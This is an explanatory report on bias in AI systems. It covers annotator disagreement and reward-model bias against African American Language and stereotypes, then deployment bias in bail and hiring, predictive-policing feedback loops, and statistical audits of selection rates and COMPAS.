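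Annotators' beliefs also affect their ratings. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. More conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, tended to rate AAL posts as more toxic. The higher annotators scored on that scale, the less racist they found anti-Black posts (r = −0.57). Race made a smaller difference. On average, Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and White annotators rated them 3.59. A developer could therefore match annotators to the population by race and still get a pool whose beliefs differ from the population's.

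### Measuring agreement

An audit of existing labels can begin with how often annotators agree. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the 2019 experiment, pairs of annotators agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone and 74% of the time on whether it offended them. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were much further apart, at 0.48 and 0.30. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 54% for the first question and 63% for the second. When one answer is very common, kappa can be low even though annotators seldom disagree. For example, two people who each call 90% of posts acceptable would agree 82% of the time by chance, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17.

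The next step is to compare agreement within a group with agreement between that group and everyone else. In the joke example, if the same three people always object and the other seven never do, 24 of the 45 possible pairs of annotators agree, or 53%. If each annotator instead objected to a random 30% of the jokes, any two would agree 58% of the time. These overall figures are similar, but in the first case agreement is 100% within each group and 0% between them, while in the second it is 58% both within and between groups.

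*GRASP* (2023) expresses this comparison as a single number, the Group Association Index, which divides agreement within a group by agreement between the group and others. A value near 1 means that members agree with outsiders about as much as with one another. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) applied the index to safety ratings of AI-generated images. It was 1.03 for Generation Z annotators as a whole and 1.38 for Black Generation Z annotators, so an audit that looked only at age would have missed a group with a distinct view.

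Low agreement does not by itself show that groups hold different views. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a person who rated the same exchange, "Hello" answered with an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Someone with no opinion about a greeting still has to enter a number. Annotators may also interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Auditors can reveal missing opinions by repeating some items later, but annotators who interpret the question differently may each answer consistently, so auditors also have to ask them what they thought it meant.

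High agreement does not show that labels are right, either. Annotators who all misread AAL in the same way would have an excellent kappa.

### Relabelling with the affected group

To check for a shared misreading, an auditor can have people from the affected group relabel a sample. The sample should include items with each existing label, and the new annotators should follow the original instructions without seeing the old labels. A new set of annotators from outside the group should label the same items, because otherwise a change in the labels could be due to the passage of time or a different workplace.

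*STAR* (2024) compared how members of a group and outsiders rated conversations in which a tester had tried to make a chatbot produce hate speech or stereotypes about that group. Members judged that the chatbot had broken the rules in 45% of cases, and outsiders in 30%. When the researchers looked at each rule separately, only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant. Members and outsiders often disagreed about indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, which members more often counted as violations.

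This kind of audit shows which labels depend on who assigns them, but it can't show whose labels are correct. It needs several people from each group, because members of the same group may disagree as much as the three AAL speakers in Deas and colleagues' study did about stereotypes.

### From preferences to a reward model

For chatbots, the labels are usually choices between two answers, which a reward model learns to turn into scores. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out the usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, in which r is an answer's score:

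probability that people prefer A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. If annotators choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. This gap is the same whether 30% of people always prefer B or everyone picks B 30% of the time, because the formula ignores who made each choice. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards the higher-scoring answer, so it may learn to give A to everybody.

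Public preference datasets rarely include detailed demographic information about their annotators, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026). The choice of annotators can change which answer is preferred. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts compared each pair of answers. In the 2,885 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the experts and the crowd workers picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

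Both groups produced the same ranking of the six chatbots in the dataset, because the disagreements largely cancelled out in the averages. Jha estimates an 86% chance that switching groups would move at least one chatbot in a ranking of ten. Because a reward model learns from individual comparisons, Jha expects the choice of annotators to affect it more than a short ranking, but did not test this.

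### Scoring matched texts

An auditor with access to a reward model can give it pairs of texts that differ in one respect and compare the scores. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, did this for 17 open reward models. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated the prompts and answers into African American Language (AAL) using rules that AAL speakers had checked. Then they counted how often each model gave the better answer the higher score.

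Accuracy was about four percentage points lower on average in African American Language than in mainstream English, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One model correctly preferred a refusal when asked in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred the answer that gave the number when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

Mire and colleagues also compared the two versions of each answer directly. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, even when the prompt was in AAL. But the translations may have sounded artificial, since AAL speakers had rated text produced by the spelling rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL and two favoured neither. This second test is also limited, because most of the texts were tweets and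 the models scored them without a prompt. The evidence that reward models penalise AAL as people write it is therefore mixed.

AAL speakers may not object to a preference for mainstream replies. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because it means the model is worse at recognising good answers.

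Another test keeps the answer the same and changes the person described in the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that one reward model gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person. This bonus does not necessarily affect the chatbot if training only compares answers to the same prompt, because every answer gets it. The paper also found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers tailored to the prompt. This can affect the chatbot, because it rewards giving different answers to people from different groups.

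The results should be broken down by type of bias. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) gave 27 models pairs of sentences, one that expressed a stereotype and one that reversed it. The results for one of these models, Skywork-8B, converted from log-odds to percentages, are as follows.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype |
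|---|---|
| Gender | 64% |
| Occupation | 58% |
| Race | 43% |
| Religion | 40% |
| All pairs | 51% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because the model's opposing preferences cancel out. The figure for religion comes from 78 pairs and could be due to chance. Of the 16 models in the study built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the reverse.

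Two tests of gender bias can give different results for the same model. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no overall preference between "she" and "he" versions of the same sentences, yet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely. These results are compatible because a model that prefers "he" for engineers and "she" for nurses could have no overall preference. The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Skywork-8B preferred the male version in 73% of pairs, but in only 61% when the prompt explicitly asked it to judge a completion.

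### Values that do not come from the annotators

Elle compared seven older reward models with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans. Each model scored every possible answer to 493 questions, and Elle converted the scores into percentages. Some models matched people more closely overall than others, but the order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, was similar across models (average correlation 0.67). The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education.

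Such patterns can come from the language model underlying a reward model as well as from the annotators, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. The paper compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences, one built from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the Llama-based model favoured "Freedom".

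Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. Narrowing the difference between Llama and Gemma on these values took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and models built from Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many. An auditor who examined only the annotators and their choices would miss these differences.

### When a language model replaces the annotator

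Developers can save money by having a language model make the comparisons, and this can work well on narrow questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model judged whether chatbot answers broke specific rules. Agreement between the model and the people (kappa 0.71) was close to agreement among the people (0.76).

Choosing the better of two answers is less well defined. Jha tested three open models, and all of them agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed a model's choice in 24% to 45% of comparisons, so showing each pair in both orders is a minimum precaution. When Jha changed only one model's required reply format, it gave the same judgement just 47% of the time.

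Replacing human annotators with models may also hide disagreement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* notes that language models used as annotators tend to agree with one another more than people do. This higher agreement means that fewer views are present, but a developer could mistake it for a sign of better labels.

The usual way to check whether a model can stand in for a human annotator is to compare it with human annotators, but this can favour the majority. *AltRA-Test* (2026) applied such a test to two simulated groups of annotators with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did. When human agreement fell below about 0.1, even a model that answered at random began to pass. The paper recommends using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2, and using other versions when a model is meant to represent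 each group.

### Is there a true label?

Calling a label biased seems to assume that a correct label exists. A diagnosis has one, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is offensive or advice is too blunt. If seven annotators accept a joke and three object to it because of such a disagreement, none of them has made a mistake.

Developers can keep the whole distribution of raters' answers. If 30% of raters found a joke offensive, its label would record that figure and who those raters were, and a model could learn to predict the figure. Someone would then have to choose and defend a threshold for removing jokes, whereas a majority vote sets it at 50% without discussion.

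The choice of annotators also depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who supply evidence from annotators who have authority to decide. If they supply evidence about harms that designers might overlook, the pool needs people with varied experience, in whatever proportions reveal the most. If they decide on behalf of the population, they should represent it, and annotators in the minority may simply have lost a fair vote.

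Ghafouri and colleagues object that some of the answers in a distribution are not opinions. In a dataset where people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Keeping every annotator may therefore preserve noise, but removing the inconsistent ones makes the standard for harmfulness stricter. They do not know whether removing those annotators would produce a better reward model.

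Keeping the distribution is also expensive. For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), 40 people rated each of 990 chatbot conversations on 24 safety questions, giving about 950,000 answers. Even with 40 people, an estimate that 30% find something unsafe has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. For a subgroup of ten, the margin is about 28 points. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports hourly rates of $28 to $90 for annotators. At $28 an hour, and assuming one minute per comparison, 100,000 comparisons would cost about $47,000 with one annotator each and $1.9 million with 40.

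A developer could limit the cost by collecting many ratings for only a sample of items and repeating a few of those items to test consistency. Keeping each annotator's answers separate, under a code instead of a name, costs very little. Jha couldn't include HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, in the comparison of experts and crowd workers because its creators had released only combined scores.

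## Deployment bias and feedback loops

An accurate model with sound labels can still cause harm if people use it for the wrong task or trust it too much. Suresh and Guttag trace deployment bias to developers who build and test a system as if it would act alone, when in practice a judge or recruiter makes the final decision. An accuracy test covers only the model, but the effect on people also depends on that decision.

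### A score used for another purpose

American courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists the 12 questions behind the score that Kentucky used for bail from 2011 to 2013. Defendants got two points if they lacked a verified local address or had lived in the area for less than a year, and one point if they had no verified means of support. These facts may help predict whether someone will turn up in court. But a judge who used the same score to decide the length of a sentence would be punishing people partly for being poor or having moved. Suresh and Guttag cite Erin Collins, who warned in 2018 that risk scores in sentencing can justify longer imprisonment on the basis of personal characteristics.

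Virginia gave its judges risk scores for sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) reports that judges changed their sentences in response but also systematically departed from the recommendations. It detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration. A test of the score's accuracy could not have predicted this result, because it depended on how judges used the score.

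A system can also be used for its original purpose but on a different population. Suppose a screening model flags 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. In the hospital that tested it, 20% of patients have the disease, so among 1,000 patients it flags 160 who are sick and 80 who are healthy, and two-thirds of its warnings are right. Among 1,000 patients at a local clinic where 5% have the disease, it flags 40 who are sick and 95 who are healthy, and only about 30% of its warnings are right. A doctor who trusts a warning as much in the clinic as in the hospital will send many healthy people for further tests.

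### Judges who overrode the advice

In June 2011, a new Kentucky law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. (Money bail is a sum that a defendant must pay to leave jail before trial.) About 90% of cases had such scores in the months before the law, but judges had set no money bail in only 32% of them. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but it rose by 4 points.

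Judges also followed the recommendation more often for White defendants than for Black defendants. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, for which the law made no recommendation. The recommendation raised the share without money bail by 17.5 points among White defendants and by 9.4 points among Black defendants. These effects are larger than the 4-point rise in releases partly because they count bail decisions, and some defendants would have paid bail and been released anyway.

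Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, and when Albright accounted for how each judge responded, the difference shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed most of the gap in who avoided money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than White defendants to avoid money bail, because they had higher scores on average, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

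Judges could already see the risk levels before the law, so the recommendation gave them little new information. In a later version of the paper, Albright (2025) estimates that the recommendation still increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off. Albright's explanation is that it let judges share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. If so, a developer can change decisions by adding the words "recommended: release" to a score, even if the predictions stay the same.

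### People who followed biased hiring advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied the opposite problem, people who follow advice they should question. Their usable data covered 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 Americans recruited online. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded decisions that included him. Each remaining decision therefore selected either two White candidates and one from the other group, or the reverse.

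Each participant first chose without advice, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers set the moderate bias by running résumés through three real language models, which preferred White candidates. They also tested the same bias in reverse. The table shows how often the recommendations favoured White candidates and how often participants chose a White majority.

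| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, favouring White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, favouring the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
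| Only the other group | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the AI was neutral or moderately biased, people's choices did not differ significantly from its choices. They resisted only severe bias, and only slightly.

Doubting the AI gave participants limited protection against its bias. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose a White majority for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by only about 4 points when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3 points when it contradicted them. They may have found the stereotypical bias easier to spot. Neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in hiring made a clear difference.

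Participants who took an Implicit Association Test before choosing candidates tended to make less stereotyped choices, with shifts of about 13 points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. This is weak support for using such tests as a safeguard. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias, so training people to recognise biased advice may be more promising.

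The candidates' equal qualifications probably made the advice easier to follow, since accepting it never meant choosing a less qualified candidate. The participants also had little time and nothing at stake, whereas Kentucky's judges are elected and can be blamed for a release that goes wrong. Professional recruiters might resist more, but *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who doubted AI sometimes accepted its inconsistent advice. Having a person make the final decision is therefore not enough to remove a model's bias, and in Kentucky the judges widened the gap.

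### How a policing model confirms its own records

Decisions can also affect the data from which the next model learns. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records list 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B. Each day, a police department sends its one patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, and the patrol finds and records one crime. The patrol goes to A on the first day, which adds to A's record, so it goes there every day. After 100 days, the records list 160 crimes in A and 40 in B. A's share has risen from 60% to 80%, although the districts are equally safe. Every new entry is a real crime, so checking the entries for errors would not reveal the problem.

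In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this process with PredPol, a program then in use in Los Angeles and other American cities. PredPol treated crimes like earthquakes, assuming that each one temporarily raised the expected number nearby. Lum and Isaac gave it police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and used a health survey to estimate where drug users lived. When they added the crimes found by patrols to the data, the program kept sending police to the same places and its predictions moved away from the estimated pattern of drug use. These places were predominantly Black neighbourhoods, according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019).

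Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved mathematically why this happens. In their model, the department chooses a district to patrol at random each day, with probabilities proportional to each district's recorded crime. If district A has 60 recorded crimes and district B has 40, the patrol has a 60% chance of going to A. If the two districts actually have equal crime, A's share of the records will eventually settle around 60%, most likely between 50% and 70%. The department may patrol for years without learning that the crime rates are the same.

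Small differences in crime make the loop worse. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and 11% in another, it will eventually spend nearly all its time in the second. A fair division would send it there about 52% of the time.

Including crimes that residents report can reduce the error, because those crimes enter the records regardless of where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues modeled patrols in two Oakland districts, where estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first. When the records contained only crimes that police had found, the simulation eventually sent every patrol there. If residents' reports have the same weight as crimes found by police and reflect the true crime rate, the researchers' formula gives a share of about 60%, which is still too high.

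### Ensign's correction

To break the loop, Ensign and colleagues discard some of the crimes that patrols find, and discard more of them in places that police visit often. If the patrol has a 60% chance of going to A, the department ignores 60% of the crimes it finds there and 40% of those it finds in B. With equal crime, the expected number of new entries is then the same in both districts:

A: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 a day

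B: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 a day

As equal numbers of entries accumulate, the original difference of 20 crimes matters less and A's share approaches 50%. The department needs to change only the data it feeds into the program, so the method works even if the vendor keeps the program secret. In simulations with PredPol, the corrected predictions remained noisy but varied around the right values.

The correction requires some patrols in every district. It would fail in the example where the patrol always goes to the district with the larger record, because nobody visits B and there are no new discoveries there to adjust. It also assumes that patrols find crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers stop more people per visit in A, the corrected records will still show too much crime there, because arrests remain a distorted proxy for crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution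 may not work when reported and discovered crimes do not track true crime rates.

Similar loops can arise wherever a decision determines which outcomes someone sees. An employer learns how well applicants work only if it hires them. SocialTalent's *AI Doesn’t Just Inherit Hiring Bias, It Invents New Ones* describes a simulation by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago in which a language model developed a hiring bias after one unlucky outcome. If a model stops hiring from a group after a bad outcome, it gets no further data from that group to show that the outcome was unrepresentative.

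### Models that learn from model-written text

Chatbots can create another loop when their output appears on the web and developers use it to train later models. Suppose women make up 40% of the people in human-written text about an occupation, and each model mentions women only 80% as often as its training text does. If every new model trained only on the previous one's output, women's share would fall to 32%, then 25.6%, and reach about 13% after five rounds. If human text still made up half of each new training set, the share in the training data would fall much less and level off:

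next share = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 0.8 × current share

The result approaches 33.3%. Continued access to human text therefore limits the damage in this example, but does not undo it.

Real models distort text in different directions. Training later models on text from the base version of OLMo 7B could widen the gender gap, while training them on OLMo 3's stories, which have a surplus of female characters, could push them the other way. Neither study trained successive models on each other's output, so the results suggest possible directions but not how far a bias would grow. To monitor such shifts, developers can label text they know a model wrote and measure each group's share separately in human and model text before each training run.

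### Log the advice and the decision

An auditor needs separate records of the model's output and of what people did with it to tell whether a gap comes from the model or from its users. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish a prediction, a recommendation, a decision and its execution, and propose a log that links them. For a bail tool, each entry could include the score, the recommendation, the judge's decision, the reason for any override and what happened afterwards. If the log kept only the final decision, an auditor could not tell from it whether the judge had agreed with the tool or overruled it.

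The auditor can then compare how often judges override the same recommendation for different groups. Suppose a tool recommends release for 1,000 White and 1,000 Black defendants, and judges override it for 200 of the White defendants and 350 of the Black defendants. Then 80% of the White defendants go free, compared with 65% of the Black defendants. The auditor should also compare people with the same score and repeat the comparison within each judge's cases, since the Kentucky gap came mostly from differences between judges.

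A low override rate can mean that the advice is good or that people accept it without thinking. To find out which, an employer could have recruiters assess some applications before they see the AI's recommendation and record both their first and final choices. If their choices move towards one group after they see the advice, the AI is influencing them, and checking the résumés can show whether the change was justified.

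### Making some decisions at random

Even a complete log doesn't record what would have happened under a different decision. As McKay points out, a lender sees its mistake when a borrower defaults, but not when it turns away someone who would have repaid. One solution is to approve a random sample of the people the model would reject.

Suppose a lender gives loans to 200 of 10,000 rejected applicants, chosen at random. If 40 default and each default costs $3,000, the lender loses $120,000, less what it earns from the other 160. It learns that about 20% of rejected applicants would default, with a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points. If only 50 of the 200 belong to a minority, the margin for that group is about 11 points, so a useful comparison between groups would need a larger sample and cost more. Borrowers who default may also end up with debts and a damaged credit record.

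Random refusals would not help, because they prevent the outcome that the auditor wants to observe, and they can do serious harm. In 2018, a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, set bail of $7,500 for Keith White, who could not pay it and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Jailing people at random would harm them in the same way without showing whether they would have turned up in court. Random approvals are also unacceptable when a mistake could kill someone, as when a hospital sends home a patient who probably needs emergency care. They are easier to defend near the cut-off, where the model is least certain, and when the possible loss is small and the organisation can compensate for it.

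Where random decisions are too dangerous, auditors can sometimes use variation that already exists. If a court assigns cases to judges roughly at random, a lenient judge will release some defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed, and auditors can observe what those defendants do after release. A policy change can also create useful variation, as in Kentucky, where after June 2011 cases just below the cut-off received a recommendation and cases just above it did not. These comparisons cover only cases on which judges differ or cases near the cut-off, so they provide little evidence about people whom every judge would detain.

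### Testing again after release

An audit at launch can become outdated even if the model stays the same. An earlier version of Stevenson and Doleac's Virginia study found that judges appeared to use the risk scores less over time, so measuring the system's effect in its first year would not have shown its later effect. An organisation should repeat its comparisons at fixed intervals and whenever it changes the model, the cut-off, the wording of the advice or the population it serves. Each round should reuse some of the same test cases, to check whether the model has changed, and add recent ones. If results stay stable on the old cases but get worse on the new ones, the population or the way staff record data about it has probably changed.

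## Auditing decision records by comparing groups

An organisation that logs its decisions can look for gaps between groups without examining the model. The simplest comparison needs only each applicant's group and whether the organisation selected them. Records of recommendations show how the software alone treats each group, while records of final decisions show the result of the whole hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, also makes this distinction.

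### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Suppose an employer invites 120 of 400 male applicants and 66 of 300 female applicants to an interview. The selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who get through, is 30% for men and 22% for women. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group:

impact ratio for women = 22% / 30% = 0.73

American auditors usually compare this figure with 0.8, a threshold from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under these guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC),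 which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called this "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio can prompt an investigation, but an employer may be able to defend the procedure as job-related and necessary for the business.

The impact ratio can make a gap look small when most applicants succeed. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a basic test, the ratio is 0.92, although women fail five times as often. Small gaps can also build up over several stages. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate, every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. An auditor should therefore calculate the ratio for the whole process as well as for each stage.

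### Ruling out chance

A gap can also arise by luck, so auditors usually test whether it is larger than chance would easily produce. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use a standard formula:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. In the example, p is 186/700, or 26.6%, and z is about 2.4. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. If the employer's choices had nothing to do with sex, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur less than 2% of the time.

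With the same rates but a tenth as many applicants, the ratio would still be 0.73, but z would fall to about 0.75. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance, though the result would not show that the employer treats women equally. With so few applicants, a single decision can also move the ratio across the four-fifths threshold. If 40 men and 30 women apply and the employer selects 12 of the men, selecting seven women gives a ratio of 0.78, and selecting eight gives 0.89.

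In very large samples, by contrast, even a small gap in selection rates can be statistically significant. If 40,000 men and 30,000 women apply, and 30% of the men and 28.5% of the women are selected, z is about 4.3 even though the ratio of the rates is 0.95. Bommasani and colleagues therefore count adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant.

### Applicants whose group is unknown

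Suppose the employer in the example also had 100 applicants who did not state their sex, and selected 30 of them. The table shows how the result depends on these applicants' sex.

| The 100 unknown applicants | Men's rate | Women's rate | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 30.0% | 22.0% | 0.73 |
| All women | 30.0% | 24.0% | 0.80 |
| The 30 selected are men, the 70 rejected are women | 34.9% | 17.8% | 0.51 |
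| The 30 selected are women, the 70 rejected are men | 25.5% | 29.1% | 1.14 |

In the last row, men have the lower selection rate, with an impact ratio of 0.88. The last two rows are unlikely, because they require the sex of the applicants who left the question blank to match the decisions perfectly. But they show that the records are consistent with a much larger gap or one in the other direction, even though sex is missing for only one applicant in eight. An auditor who reported only the 0.73 would be assuming that the applicants who left the question blank resemble those who answered it.

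### One job at a time

Combining records from several jobs can create a gap between groups that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply for one job, and the employer accepts half of each group. For another job, 200 men and 800 women apply, and the employer accepts a tenth of each group. Overall, the employer accepts 42% of the men and 18% of the women, a ratio of 0.43, even though it accepts men and women at the same rate for each job.

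Combining jobs can also hide gaps in selection rates. Bommasani and colleagues note that software could recommend only men for doctors' jobs and only women for nurses' jobs, yet select men and women at the same overall rate. To see how often this happens, they obtained records of about 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, a company whose software scored applicants on how they played online games. The records covered 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

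Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, well above the threshold. But when the researchers examined positions separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions that had enough data. About 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. If the software had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications.

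Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, since about one comparison in 20 can look significant by chance. The researchers used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the positions it flags. Without it, the figure would have been 17.6%. Other adverse impact probably went uncounted, because about 60% of applicants had no recorded race and the analysis left out positions where too few people had reported theirs. These gaps remained even though the company had tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

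Even separate ratios for every job would not show how often the same person was rejected everywhere. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Some people were rejected everywhere because the models, all from one company, scored them on largely the same games. An employer cannot detect this from its own records alone.

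### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

Selection rates do not show whether the decisions were right, but an auditor can compare error rates if the records also include a later outcome. The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. In the table, a medium or high score counts as a flag.

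| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased because it wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as White defendants and wrongly cleared White defendants more often. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a flag meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. Northpointe was using a simple form of calibration, the standard under which a score has the same meaning for everyone.

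The two standards conflict when groups have different base rates, meaning here that different shares of their members reoffend. Suppose that, in each of two groups of 1,000 people, a score flags 70% of those who will reoffend, and 70% of the people it flags do reoffend. In group A, 500 people reoffend. The score flags 500 people, of whom 350 reoffend and 150 do not. Those 150 are 30% of the 500 people in the group who do not reoffend. In group B, 400 people reoffend. The score flags 400 people, of whom 280 reoffend and 120 do not. Those 120 are 20% of the 600 people in the group who do not reoffend.

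Alexandra Chouldechova published the general formula in 2017:

false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × d

Here p is the base rate, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and d is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. If v and d are the same in both groups but p differs, the false-alarm rates must differ too. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores with many levels. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that measures used to audit hiring software are also incompatible with one another. For example, selecting the same share of people from each group can conflict with selecting the same share of qualified people from each group.

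The mathematics does not determine which standard a court should use. A defendant who would not have reoffended has most reason to care about false alarms, while a judge needs to know what risk a score represents. A court could equalise the false-alarm rates by using different cut-offs for Black and White defendants, but a flag would then indicate a different risk for each group. Calibration alone is also a weak standard. If every defendant's score were the average risk of their racial group, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish between members of the same group.

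The base rates may also reflect measurement bias. If police detect a larger share of the offences that Black people commit, part of the 12-point difference in the table comes from unequal detection. An auditor should check for this before accepting that the standards must conflict.

### Judging decisions by what happened next

When outcomes are known only for the people selected, as with loans, auditors can use a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. If a lender holds one group to a higher standard, its approved borrowers from that group should repay more often than its other borrowers. Equal repayment rates would suggest that the lender held everyone to the same standard.

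This test can raise a false alarm. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. In group A, half the borrowers have a 95% chance and half have a 75% chance. In group B, a fifth have a 95% chance and the rest have a 75% chance. Group A will repay 85% of its loans and group B 79%, so the lender seems more lenient with group B, although it used the same cut-off for both.

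The test can also miss discrimination. Suppose instead that half of group B's applicants have an 85% chance of repaying and half have a 75% chance. The lender approves only those with an 85% chance, while still approving applicants from group A with a 75% chance. Borrowers in both groups will repay 85% of their loans, so the lender passes the test. Yet it rejects half of group B's applicants, who are as likely to repay as half of its borrowers in group A.

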